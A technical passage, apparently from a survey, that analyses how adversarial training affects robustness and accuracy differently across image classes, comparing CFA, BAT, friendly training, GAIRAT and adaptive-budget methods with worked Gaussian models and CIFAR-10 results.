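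Class +1 is $K$ times as wide as class −1. The best linear classifier again weights all coordinates equally, so it adds them up to get $s = x_1 + \cdots + x_d$ and predicts class +1 when $s + b > 0$. Only $b$ is left to choose. The clean errors are

$$R(+1) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d\eta + b}{K\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad R(-1) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d\eta - b}{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, as before. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best value of $b$ for ordinary training:

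$$b = g(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta - K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

As in the model of Lee and colleagues, the attack has the same effect as moving the classes closer together. Here each class moves by $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, so adversarial training gives $b = g(\eta - \epsilon)$. Xu and colleagues show that $g$ increases with $\eta$, so a larger budget lowers $b$ and moves the boundary, at $s = -b$, towards the wide class.

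In the illustrated example, the wide class has its centre at $(2, 2)$ and variance 2, the narrow class has its centre at $(-2, -2)$ and variance 1, and the budget is 0.5. The centres are 8 apart along $s$. Ordinary training puts the boundary 4.56 from the wide class's centre and 3.44 from the narrow one's, because the wide class needs more room. The attack shifts each class 1 toward the boundary, which leaves 6 to divide. The best division gives 3.35 to the wide class and 2.65 to the narrow one, so the wide class loses 1.21 and the narrow class loses 0.79. Without the attack, each distance is 1 larger, so this new boundary is 4.35 from the wide class's centre and 3.65 from the narrow one's.

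The table gives the resulting errors, calculated from the formulas.

| Training | Clean error, wide class (%) | Clean error, narrow class (%) | Robust error, wide class (%) | Robust error, narrow class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.12 | 0.76 | 3.74 | 4.25 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 4.68 | 3.06 |

The average clean error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while the gap between the classes almost triples. So in this model, lower average accuracy cannot explain the wider gap.

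The last two columns show that adversarial training lowers the model's average robust error slightly, from 3.99% to 3.87%, by making the wide class less robust. In real networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, it made even cats more robust. A deep network can learn new features that help both classes, while a linear classifier with one adjustable parameter can only make one class more accurate by making the other less accurate.

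The narrow class's gain in clean accuracy is also unrealistic, because every CIFAR-10 class had a higher clean error after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues fix this by adding many weak features, each smaller than the budget. A classifier trained normally uses all of them and makes few mistakes on either class. The attack can reverse these features, so a classifier trained adversarially has to give them up, which raises clean error for both classes, and more for the wide one.

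### A class with a less reliable feature

A class can also be vulnerable because its robust features are less dependable, without being any more spread out. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA* (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training), build their model on this idea. Each example has one robust feature $x_1$, which is either +1 or −1, and $d$ weak features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_y \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p_y \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

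The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and $p_{+1} > p_{-1} > 1/2$. The attack is too small to flip $x_1$, but it can shift each weak feature. Class −1 is the vulnerable class because $x_1$ is wrong more often for it. The classifier is

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \cdots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right)$$

and the single number $w$ says how far it relies on the robust feature rather than the weak ones. The clean accuracy $A_y$ and the robust accuracy $R_y$ at a test budget of $2\eta$ are

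$$A_y = p_y\,\Phi\left(\frac{d\eta + w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi\left(\frac{d\eta - w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$$R_y = p_y\,\Phi\left(\frac{-d\eta + w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi\left(\frac{-d\eta - w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

A budget of $2\eta$ is just enough to reverse the average of every weak feature, so $\eta$ changes sign in the second line.

By Theorem 1, class −1 has lower clean and robust accuracy at every positive $w$, because each formula is a weighted average of two values, with weight $p_y$ on the larger.

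Theorem 2 connects $w$ to the training budget. The best classifier for a training budget $\epsilon$ below $\eta$ has

$$w = \frac{1}{2(\eta - \epsilon)} \ln\frac{p_{+1} + p_{-1}}{2 - p_{+1} - p_{-1}}$$

so a stronger training attack increases its reliance on the robust feature.

Theorem 3 gives the value of $w$ at which each class has its highest clean accuracy, $\frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$. The vulnerable class reaches its peak at a smaller $w$ than the resistant class. Comparing this with the formula in Theorem 2 shows that the best shared $w$ lies between the two peaks even with no attack in training. Any increase in the budget therefore immediately lowers the vulnerable class's clean accuracy, while the resistant class's at first rises.

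By Theorem 4, once $w$ is past both peaks, increasing it further lowers clean accuracy more for the vulnerable class than for the other class. It also raises the robust accuracy of both classes, but by less for the vulnerable one.

The table gives an example with one weak feature, $p_{+1} = 0.85$, $p_{-1} = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.4$, which makes the test budget 0.8.

| Training budget | $w$ | Clean accuracy, vulnerable class (%) | Clean accuracy, resistant class (%) | Robust accuracy, vulnerable class (%) | Robust accuracy, resistant class (%) |
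|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 72.0 | 84.7 | 62.0 | 74.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.09 | 70.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 84.7 |

The vulnerable class gains 7.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy. The resistant class gains 10.0 points of robust accuracy and loses no clean accuracy. As $w$ grows further, the robust accuracies approach 70% and 85%, the rates at which $x_1$ is right, and no training budget can raise them above those rates.

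Wei and colleagues say that Theorems 3 and 4 highlight the harm of strong attacks to the vulnerable class. In their model, strong attacks harm that class's clean accuracy and its position relative to the other class. Its robust accuracy never falls, however strong the attack, whereas it does fall in Xu and colleagues' example. The theorems don't cover separate budgets, since they vary one attack strength that applies to both classes.

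### Eight networks, eight budgets

Real networks behave in a way that the *CFA* model does not predict. Wei and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Each network used a different budget, between 2/255 and 16/255, for all classes. They tested every network with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. They averaged each class's robust accuracy over 20 epochs because the worst class's accuracy could change by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next.

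Between epochs 101 and 120, when robust accuracy was at its highest, the resistant classes became steadily more robust as the training budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255. But the vulnerable classes became less robust once the budget exceeded 8/255, most clearly birds, cats and deer. Between epochs 181 and 200, every class gained from larger budgets.

The later gains probably come from less robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy on new images late in training. By the last epoch, the networks with budgets above 8/255 had higher overall robust accuracy than the 8/255 network, but at their best epochs they were hardly any better. Overfitting leaves plenty to recover. Over five runs of standard adversarial training at 8/255, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, was 46.7% at the best epoch and 43.0% at the last. For the worst class, it was 20.1% and 15.5%.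 (Wei and colleagues chose the best epoch by adding the average and worst-class figures together, which favours it slightly in both.)

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) suggests why larger budgets might reduce overfitting. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise its score for "truck". Early in training, the network learns such shared features because they reduce the loss. Later, when the loss on training images is already low, the network can reduce it further by dropping these features, but it then does worse on new images. With a very large budget, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to drop later.

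They measured this by scoring the similarity between the features a network uses for different classes. The table gives the score and the robust accuracy at the best and last epochs.

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, last | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
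| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The drop in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. However, accuracy is so much lower at the larger budgets that each network was probably tested at its own training budget. As a share of the best accuracy, the drop barely changes, at 11%, 12% and 10%. The score fits the proposed mechanism better than the accuracy does, and neither column separates vulnerable classes from resistant ones.

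For budgets up to 8/255 the trend is reversed, and larger budgets make overfitting worse. Overfitting is therefore most severe near the usual budget, so a comparison at the last epoch will make almost any larger budget look better than it is. The results from epochs 101 to 120 are more relevant to engineers who keep the best version of a network, as most do. Those results suggest that a shared budget above 8/255 makes the bird, cat and deer classes more vulnerable to attacks at 8/255. But each budget had only one network, and averaging neighbouring epochs does not remove the variation between training runs.

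### Raising the weight on robustness

In TRADES, raising the weight $1/\lambda$ on the robustness term also strengthens training without changing the budget. Wei and colleagues varied this weight from 1 to 8 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over epochs 151 to 170. In line with Theorem 4, higher weights made resistant classes more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, while birds, cats and deer gained little robustness and lost a lot of clean accuracy.

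As a numerical check, the table shows how many percentage points each error changed in Xu and colleagues' TRADES results when the weight rose from 1 to 6. ResNet18 and WRN28 are two network designs, and SVHN is the house-number dataset.

| Dataset and network | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | +5.0 | +7.9 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
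| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | +2.9 | +3.9 | −5.5 | −4.9 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | +0.6 | +4.8 | −4.9 | −1.7 |
| SVHN, WRN28 | +2.6 | +3.5 | −5.4 | −2.7 |

In all four cases, the worst class lost more clean accuracy than the average class and gained less robust accuracy. The worst class may differ between the two weights, so these changes are in the lowest accuracy across classes, not in the accuracy of one particular class. The stronger shared setting widened the gap between the worst class and the average, but it still reduced the worst robust error every time.

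### Disparity that grows with the budget

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) report the opposite result for the weakest classes in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They tested with budgets of 16/255 and 20/255, so the test attack was always at least as strong as the training attack. They measured disparity as the variance of robust accuracy across classes.

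The table shows their figures for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, at 16/255. The last column is the square root of their variance, so it has the same units as the accuracies.

| Training budget | Cats (%) | Deer (%) | Horses (%) | Ships (%) | Average of all classes (%) | Standard deviation across classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
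| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

Ships gained 28.2 points and cats lost 4.2. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "sacrifices" the vulnerable classes to raise the average.

It is doubtful that cats lost robustness, because their accuracy was measured with FGSM, a one-step attack. The network trained at 4/255 had an average robust accuracy of 28.9% under FGSM but only 3.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same test budget. If cats were below average under PGD too, their robust accuracy was less than 3.3%, far below the 12.0% in the first row, and a larger training budget may have made them more robust.

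Under PGD, the standard deviation across classes grew with the training budget, as it did under FGSM, rising from 2.6 points at 4/255 to 12.4 at 16/255. But average accuracy under PGD was only 3.3% at 4/255, so every class was close to zero and there was little room for a spread. Relative to the average, the standard deviation fell from 79% to 52% under PGD, whereas it rose from 38% to 48% under FGSM.

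Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about two Gaussian classes, much like those of Xu and colleagues but with centres and class frequencies that can differ. According to the theorem, the variance of robust accuracy grows with the training budget if the class they treat as vulnerable is at least as spread out as the other. The proof shows that one class's robust error falls as the budget grows and the other's rises. But the variance grows only if the class whose error rises already has the higher error, which is not always the case. In the worked example above, ordinary training leaves the wide class with the lower robust error, 3.74% against 4.25%. As the training budget increases, the two errors converge until they meet at a budget of about 0.12, then move apart. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude such cases.

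To explain the result, Ma and colleagues consider two classes of equal spread. The disparity then arises only because one class is more common than the other. If both were equally common, the best boundary would stay midway between their centres at every budget. Class frequency cannot explain the disparity in CIFAR-10, where all classes have the same number of images.

### From a shared budget to separate ones

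From their sweeps, Wei and colleagues conclude that each class needs its own suitable budget, and their training method gives vulnerable classes smaller ones. The sweeps do show that classes respond differently to a common budget. The step to separate budgets needs more, because raising a shared budget does two things to cats. It strengthens the attack on cats, and it strengthens the attack on dogs, deer and every other class that competes with them. If $R_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is the robust accuracy of cats and $\epsilon_j$ is the training budget of class $j$, a small change in the shared budget has the effect

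$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{cat}}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_{\mathrm{cat}}}{\partial \epsilon_j}$$

Sweeping the shared budget changes every class's budget at once, so it measures only their combined effect. An engineer setting a budget for cats needs to know the effect of the cats' budget alone, which can have the opposite sign from the combined effect.

In the Gaussian example of Xu and colleagues, a shared budget of 0.5 raises the clean error of the wide class, the more vulnerable one, from 1.12% to 1.48%. Attacking only the wide class in training moves the boundary away from it and lowers its clean error to 0.66%, while attacking only the narrow class raises the wide class's error to 2.38%. All of the harm to the wide class therefore comes from the attack on the narrow class, and reducing only the wide class's budget would increase its error. Deep networks may behave differently,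 but only experiments that change one class's budget and keep the others fixed can show whether they do.

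## Stopping each attack at the decision boundary

Adversarial training can vary attack strength without setting a budget for each class by stopping each attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Sun and colleagues use this rule in Balance Adversarial Training (BAT). They argue that classes that are easy to attack need smaller perturbations and those that are hard to attack need stronger ones. BAT does weaken attacks on vulnerable images, but it never exceeds the usual budget.

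### How the stopping rule works

For each training image, BAT runs PGD with steps of 2/255, a cap of 8/255 and at most ten steps. Before every step, the program checks whether the network still classifies the current version of the image correctly. If so, it saves that version and takes another step; otherwise, it ends the attack. This leaves two boundary examples, the last version that the network got right and the first that it got wrong, and the program trains the network on both. As in TRADES, each step moves the network's prediction away from its prediction for the clean image, so the attack uses the correct label only for the check.

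Suppose the attack first succeeds on a cat at step 2 and on a dog at step 7, and never succeeds on a car. The table shows what the program saves in each case and the most that any pixel value could have changed.

| Image | Last correct version | First wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | After step 1, up to 2/255 | After step 2, up to 4/255 |
| Dog | After step 6, up to 8/255 | After step 7, up to 8/255 |
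| Car | After step 9, up to 8/255 | None, so the version after step 10, up to 8/255 |

The attack on the dog can reach the cap at step 4 and use the remaining steps to search for a perturbation that crosses the boundary within the same budget. The attack on the car runs for all ten steps, so BAT uses its final result, as ordinary adversarial training would.

If the network misclassifies an image before the attack, the program stops at once and uses the clean image in place of both boundary examples. The network then learns nothing from that image about resisting attacks. This affects vulnerable classes most, because they have the most such images.

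Let $t_i$ be the step at which the attack on image $i$ first succeeds, with $t_i = 0$ if the network is wrong from the start. The image's effective budget is then

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\min(2t_i,\, 8)}{255}$$

and it is 8/255 if the attack never succeeds. Suppose that, out of 100 cats, the network misclassifies 30 before the attack and 20 more at step 2, while the other 50 last until at least step 4. Their average effective budget is 4.8/255. If the corresponding numbers for cars are 5, 5 and 90, the average is 7.4/255. Cars get stronger attacks than cats, but still weaker ones on average than under ordinary adversarial training.

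Whatever its class, an image far from the decision boundary gets the full attack under this formula, while one close to it gets a short attack. Classes differ in attack strength only because some have more images near the boundary, although Sun and colleagues describe BAT as adjusting the strength of the attack on each class.

### Training on the two boundary examples

For BAT's first loss, Sun and colleagues take the TRADES loss and change the images in both terms:

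$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} = \sum_i \left\{ \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x_i^{\text{right}}), y_i\right) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i^{\text{wrong}})\right) \right\}$$

Here $x_i^{\text{right}}$ is the last correct version and $x_i^{\text{wrong}}$ is the first wrong one. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The full expression is called the source-class loss, after the class of the attacked image.

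TRADES computes its cross-entropy term on the clean image, while BAT computes it on an image that has already been through part of an attack (nine steps for the car). BAT therefore makes this term harder for resistant images, even though their budget is unchanged.

The second loss, the target-class loss, is meant to counter the pull that some classes exert on attacked images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \sum_i \left\{ \mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,f(x_i^{\text{right}})\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,f(x_i^{\text{wrong}})\right) \right\}$$

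$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. BAT minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$, where $\mu$ sets the weight of the second loss.

On the last correct version, the two losses together amount to label smoothing, a technique that replaces a label of "100% cat" with a less certain one. With ten classes, their sum is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of

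$$p_y = \frac{1 + \mu/10}{1 + \mu}$$

and divides the rest equally. For $\mu = 0.25$, that is 82% for the correct class and 2% for each of the others.

A less certain label makes sense near a decision boundary. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT* (customized adversarial training), point out that when there are two classes, a perfect model should give each a 50% probability for an image exactly on the boundary. With ten classes, a uniform distribution is a poor equivalent, because an image halfway between a cat and a dog should get about 50% for each and almost nothing for "truck".

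To justify using boundary examples in the second loss, Sun and colleagues adapt a penalty from research on fair classification:

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (\delta_i - \hat{\delta}_i)\, d_\theta(x_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, $\hat{\delta}_i$ is the average of its perturbations over the steps of the attack, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is its distance to the decision boundary. They argue that the penalty is smaller for boundary examples, which lie closer to the average perturbation than the clean image or the fully attacked one does. But the penalty does not involve the classes at all, so a small value does not show that the network treats them equally.

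### Which part of the method helps

Sun and colleagues tested variants of BAT on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The table compares their error rates with those of ordinary TRADES at a weight of 6.

| Images in the first loss | Images in the uniform term | Average clean error (%) | Worst-class clean error (%) | Average robust error (%) | Worst-class robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
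| Boundary examples | Both boundary examples | 12.9 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Boundary examples | First wrong version only | 17.5 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 70.3 |
| Boundary examples | Last correct version only | 16.7 | 30.8 | 46.1 | 74.5 |
| Boundary examples | Fixed ten-step attack | 17.5 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| Boundary examples | No uniform term | 15.0 | 28.8 | 46.9 or 47.9 | 73.9 |
| Clean image and fixed attack | Both boundary examples | 16.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 77.7 |
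| Clean image and fixed attack (TRADES) | No uniform term | 15.8 | 36.3 | 47.4 | 73.8 |

One average is uncertain because the published numbers do not add up. For boundary examples without the uniform term, the clean error of 15.01% and the boundary error of 31.89% sum to 46.90%, but Sun and colleagues report a robust error of 47.90% in both the preprint and the AAAI conference version.

Replacing the boundary examples in the first loss with the clean image and a fixed attack raised the worst-class robust error from 70.3% to 77.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that boundary examples play a critical role. However, the replacement both stopped the attack from ending early and returned the cross-entropy term to clean images, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered.

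Boundary examples without the uniform term had a worst-class robust error of 73.9%, practically the same as TRADES. They did reduce the worst-class clean error, from 36.3% to 28.8%. The uniform term did not help by itself either, since adding it to fixed attacks gave a higher worst-class robust error than TRADES. Only the combination improved on TRADES for the worst class under attack. (The comparison with TRADES assumes that BAT used a similar weight $\beta$.)

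Applying the uniform term to either boundary example alone raised the average clean error, but oddly, applying it to both lowered the error. This may be a real interaction, but Sun and colleagues report only one figure for each variant, and worst-class robust accuracy varies widely from one epoch to the next. The gain of 3.6 points from the uniform term could therefore be partly chance.

Cheng and colleagues observe that networks trained with label smoothing tend to do better against PGD than against the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. BAT's uniform term has a similar smoothing effect, so measuring how much of its gain is real requires attacks stronger than PGD.

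### The case for milder attacks

Stopping early was not a new idea. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, had already proposed friendly adversarial training, which looks for the mildest perturbation that still makes the network confidently wrong:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f(x'), y) - \min_k L(f(x'), k) \ge \rho$$

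The constraint requires the loss for the correct label $y$ to exceed the loss for the label the network predicts by at least $\rho$. If no perturbation within the budget meets this constraint, the method uses the strongest attack it can find.

In practice, the program runs PGD and stops $\tau$ steps after the first mistake. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* gives the rule for the version based on TRADES, which in the notation used here is

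$$t_i^{\text{stop}} = \min\left\{ t_i + \tau,\; T \right\}$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses $\tau = 2$. With $\tau = 0$, the agreement term is the same as in BAT's source-class loss, and the two methods differ only in the image they use for cross-entropy.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues give several reasons for stopping attacks early. One is that attacked cat images are hard to learn once they have ended up among the dog images. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted one inner layer's output in two dimensions. The classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, and much less mixed when each attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. The plot illustrates the problem more than it measures it, because two dimensions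 leave out most of what the layer computes.

They also prove a bound on robust error, which counts an image as misclassified whether the attack ends just across the boundary or far beyond it. A loss measured at the mildest confident mistake is therefore enough to bound robust error. This bound is tighter than the one TRADES is based on, but that does not guarantee that training will produce a more robust network.

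Attacks that stop early can still get stronger as training goes on. If the network learns to withstand the two-step attack on the cat, the next attack on that image will need at least three steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the average attack did get longer during training, with slight jumps when they cut the learning rate. The method therefore raises the difficulty at a pace the network can manage, and it saves computation because early attacks are short. The argument is weakest for images on which the network never improves, because attacks on them may stay well below 8/255 until the end of training, while the test attack will use the full budget.

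In their experiments, clean accuracy fell as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around $\tau = 2$. They concluded that friendly training improves clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. A later comparison on CIFAR-10 by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, supports this only for the weaker of two attacks. At the best epoch, friendly training had a clean accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 86.9% for standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was less than a point lower under 20-step PGD, but under a longer version of PGD with five random starts it was 46.1%, compared with 51.3%. At the last epoch, the gap under the longer attack was only 0.3 points.

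Friendly training can also use a higher cap than standard adversarial training. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues raised the cap above about 15/255, the robust accuracy of standard training dropped sharply, while friendly training with a small $\tau$ stayed robust to PGD. Neither did well against C&W at the highest caps. For a larger network, raising friendly training's cap from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 46.1% to 49.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 87.0%.

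A higher cap would bring BAT closer to what Sun and colleagues argue for. The attack on the cat would still stop at step 2, but the attack on the car could go beyond 8/255. But the results for friendly training at 16/255 are averages, so they do not show which classes gained.

### A budget for every image

A PGD attack that moves in steps of 2/255 finds the decision boundary only roughly. If the boundary is 2.5/255 away, the first wrong version may have changed by 4/255. Ding and colleagues, whose theorem recommends lowering the loss exactly at the nearest boundary point, locate that point more carefully in max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. They run PGD once to find a direction, then lengthen or shorten the perturbation along it, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. The loss is

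$$\sum_{\substack{i \text{ correct} \\ d_i < d_{\max}}} \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x_i + \delta_i^*), y_i\right) + \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x_j), y_j\right)$$

where $\delta_i^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation found and $d_i$ is its length. Images that the network already misclassifies appear without any perturbation, much as in BAT. Correctly classified images farther than $d_{\max}$ from the boundary drop out of the loss. Because $d_{\max}$ can be larger than the test budget, a resistant image can face a stronger attack in training than in the test.

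Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a budget for every image and update it once per epoch. The program tries an attack slightly larger than the stored budget and raises the budget if the network withstands it. If not, the program tries an attack at the stored budget and lowers the budget if that attack succeeds. The rule sets no upper limit on the budgets. Training begins with about ten epochs at a fixed budget, because a new network fails against nearly every attack and the update rule would quickly shrink all the budgets.

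They argue that a fixed budget can be impossible to satisfy. In their example, some images within 8/255 of a bird are images of deer, so a network that labelled everything in that range "bird" would get those deer wrong. However, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues showing that the classes in standard image datasets are separate. If two classes are more than twice the budget apart, the sets around their images do not overlap, and some classifier could satisfy the budget for every image. The difficulty would then be finding that classifier with a real network and limited data.

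On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues found that their adaptive budgets raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, they compared a ResNet-50 trained with adaptive budgets to one trained with a fixed budget of 16/255. The ImageNet attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that can succeed with any wrong class.

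| Test budget | Accuracy, fixed training budget (%) | Accuracy, adaptive training budgets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| 12/255 | 44.7 | 39.9 |
| 16/255 | 35.8 | 22.7 |

Adaptive budgets gave higher accuracy against attacks of up to 8/255 and lower accuracy from 12/255. Smaller training budgets for vulnerable images can therefore help against weak attacks but hurt against strong ones, so an engineer needs to know which kind to expect.

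Cheng and colleagues start every image at a budget of zero and raise it by a small amount each time an attack fails, up to a maximum. They never lower it. They also make the label less certain as the budget grows:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\epsilon_i\, u$$

where $y_i$ is the original label, $u$ is a randomly drawn set of class probabilities and $c$ is a constant. They suggest that unchanged labels may be one reason why adaptive budgets alone do not work well. BAT's ablation shows a similar pattern, since boundary examples lowered the worst-class robust error only together with the uniform term.

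Their evidence against large fixed budgets includes a case in which a larger budget did harm even though the network fit the attacked training images. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested each version at 0.01. All three classified more than 99% of attacked training images correctly, but accuracy on attacked test images fell from 69.8% at the smallest training budget to 66.0% at the largest.

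### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, also counts the steps that PGD needs to fool the network, but uses the count differently. Every attack runs to the end, and the count determines how much the image contributes to the loss:

$$w_i = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa_i/K)\right)}{2}$$

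where $\kappa_i$ is the number of steps before the first mistake and $K$ is the maximum. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, the cat that fails at step 2 gets a weight of 0.998, the dog that fails at step 7 gets 0.018, and the car that never fails gets 0.00005. The program then rescales the weights within each batch. If these three images made up a whole batch, the cat would account for 98% of the total weight.

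GAIRAT and friendly training both start from the fact that even large networks cannot fit all their adversarial examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues respond by making the examples near the boundary easier. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead want the network to use its limited capacity on those examples, because they affect the boundary's position most. They argue that, as training goes on, the growing number of images that resist attack outweigh the few that are still vulnerable, which causes robust overfitting. The cat in the example therefore has less influence under friendly training and more under GAIRAT.

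Sun and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. On the worst class, one method did better than standard adversarial training and the other did worse.

| Method | Worst-class clean error (%) | Worst-class robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly training | 27.8 | 83.2 |
| Standard adversarial training | 31.4 | 81.2 |
| GAIRAT | 34.9 | 79.3 |

These differences of about two points in robust error come from single figures under one attack. They fit the expected trade-off, in which milder treatment of vulnerable images improves clean accuracy and harsher treatment improves robustness. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT defends better against some attacks than others, so its advantage under PGD may not hold under other attacks.

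The strength of an attack and the weight of the image can also be set independently. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods, stopping attacks early but giving more weight to images near the boundary. At the best epoch, the combination had a clean accuracy of 88.6%, close to friendly training's 89.2%. Its robust accuracy under the longer PGD attack was 53.5%, compared with 46.1% for friendly training and 55.6% for GAIRAT. An engineer can therefore give cats a smaller budget without also giving them less influence on the network.

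### One setting per image or one per class

Most of these methods aim to improve the average over all images, which does not necessarily help the worst class. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, five times each, and tested them with AutoAttack. At the best epoch, worst-class robust accuracy was 17.2% for friendly training, 20.1% for standard adversarial training and 21.7% for TRADES. The gap between friendly and standard training is unlikely to be chance, since each had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs. At the last epoch, the two differed by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. On clean images, friendly training had the higher worst-class accuracy, at 69.2% compared with 63.9% for standard training.

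Wei and colleagues tested only one image-by-image method, friendly training, so their experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that adapting to individual images does not help fairness. Friendly training both adapts to each image and weakens attacks on vulnerable ones, and either could have lowered the worst-class result. MMA and GAIRAT treat images individually in other ways and might give different results.

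Adding a separate budget for each class to friendly training raised its worst-class robust accuracy from 17.2% to 18.9%, so the class budgets provided a benefit that stopping each attack early had not. But standard adversarial training without class budgets still did better, at 20.1%.

Their argument for adapting by class is that it is more stable. A single attack on a single image either succeeds or fails, and a small change in the network can reverse the outcome. A setting based on a whole class averages over many images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and if their outcomes varied independently, the standard deviation of the class's accuracy would be at most

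$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. In reality the outcomes are linked, because a shift in the boundary between cats and dogs affects many cats at once. The large swings in worst-class accuracy from epoch to epoch suggest that class averages are much less steady than this calculation implies. A class setting also gives the same budget to an unmistakable cat and to one that looks like a dog.

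Zhou, Yang and Wu, in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, report much better results from a method that adapts to each image. It perturbs some training images to raise the loss and others to lower it, and a second network chooses the balance for each image. On CIFAR-10, the version with a separate budget for each image had a worst-class robust error of 48.1%, compared with 82.7% for standard adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues tested only with ten-step PGD, and an average robust error of 28.6% is so low for a network of this size that it needs confirming with a stronger attack. The method also uses class-level information, since the second network receives the average loss of each class and the training objective limits how far any class's error may exceed the average.

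They also tried the same method with a separate perturbation budget for each class. The average robust error was slightly higher, at 29.3%, but the worst-class robust error fell from 48.1% to 44.4%.

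## Setting a budget for each class

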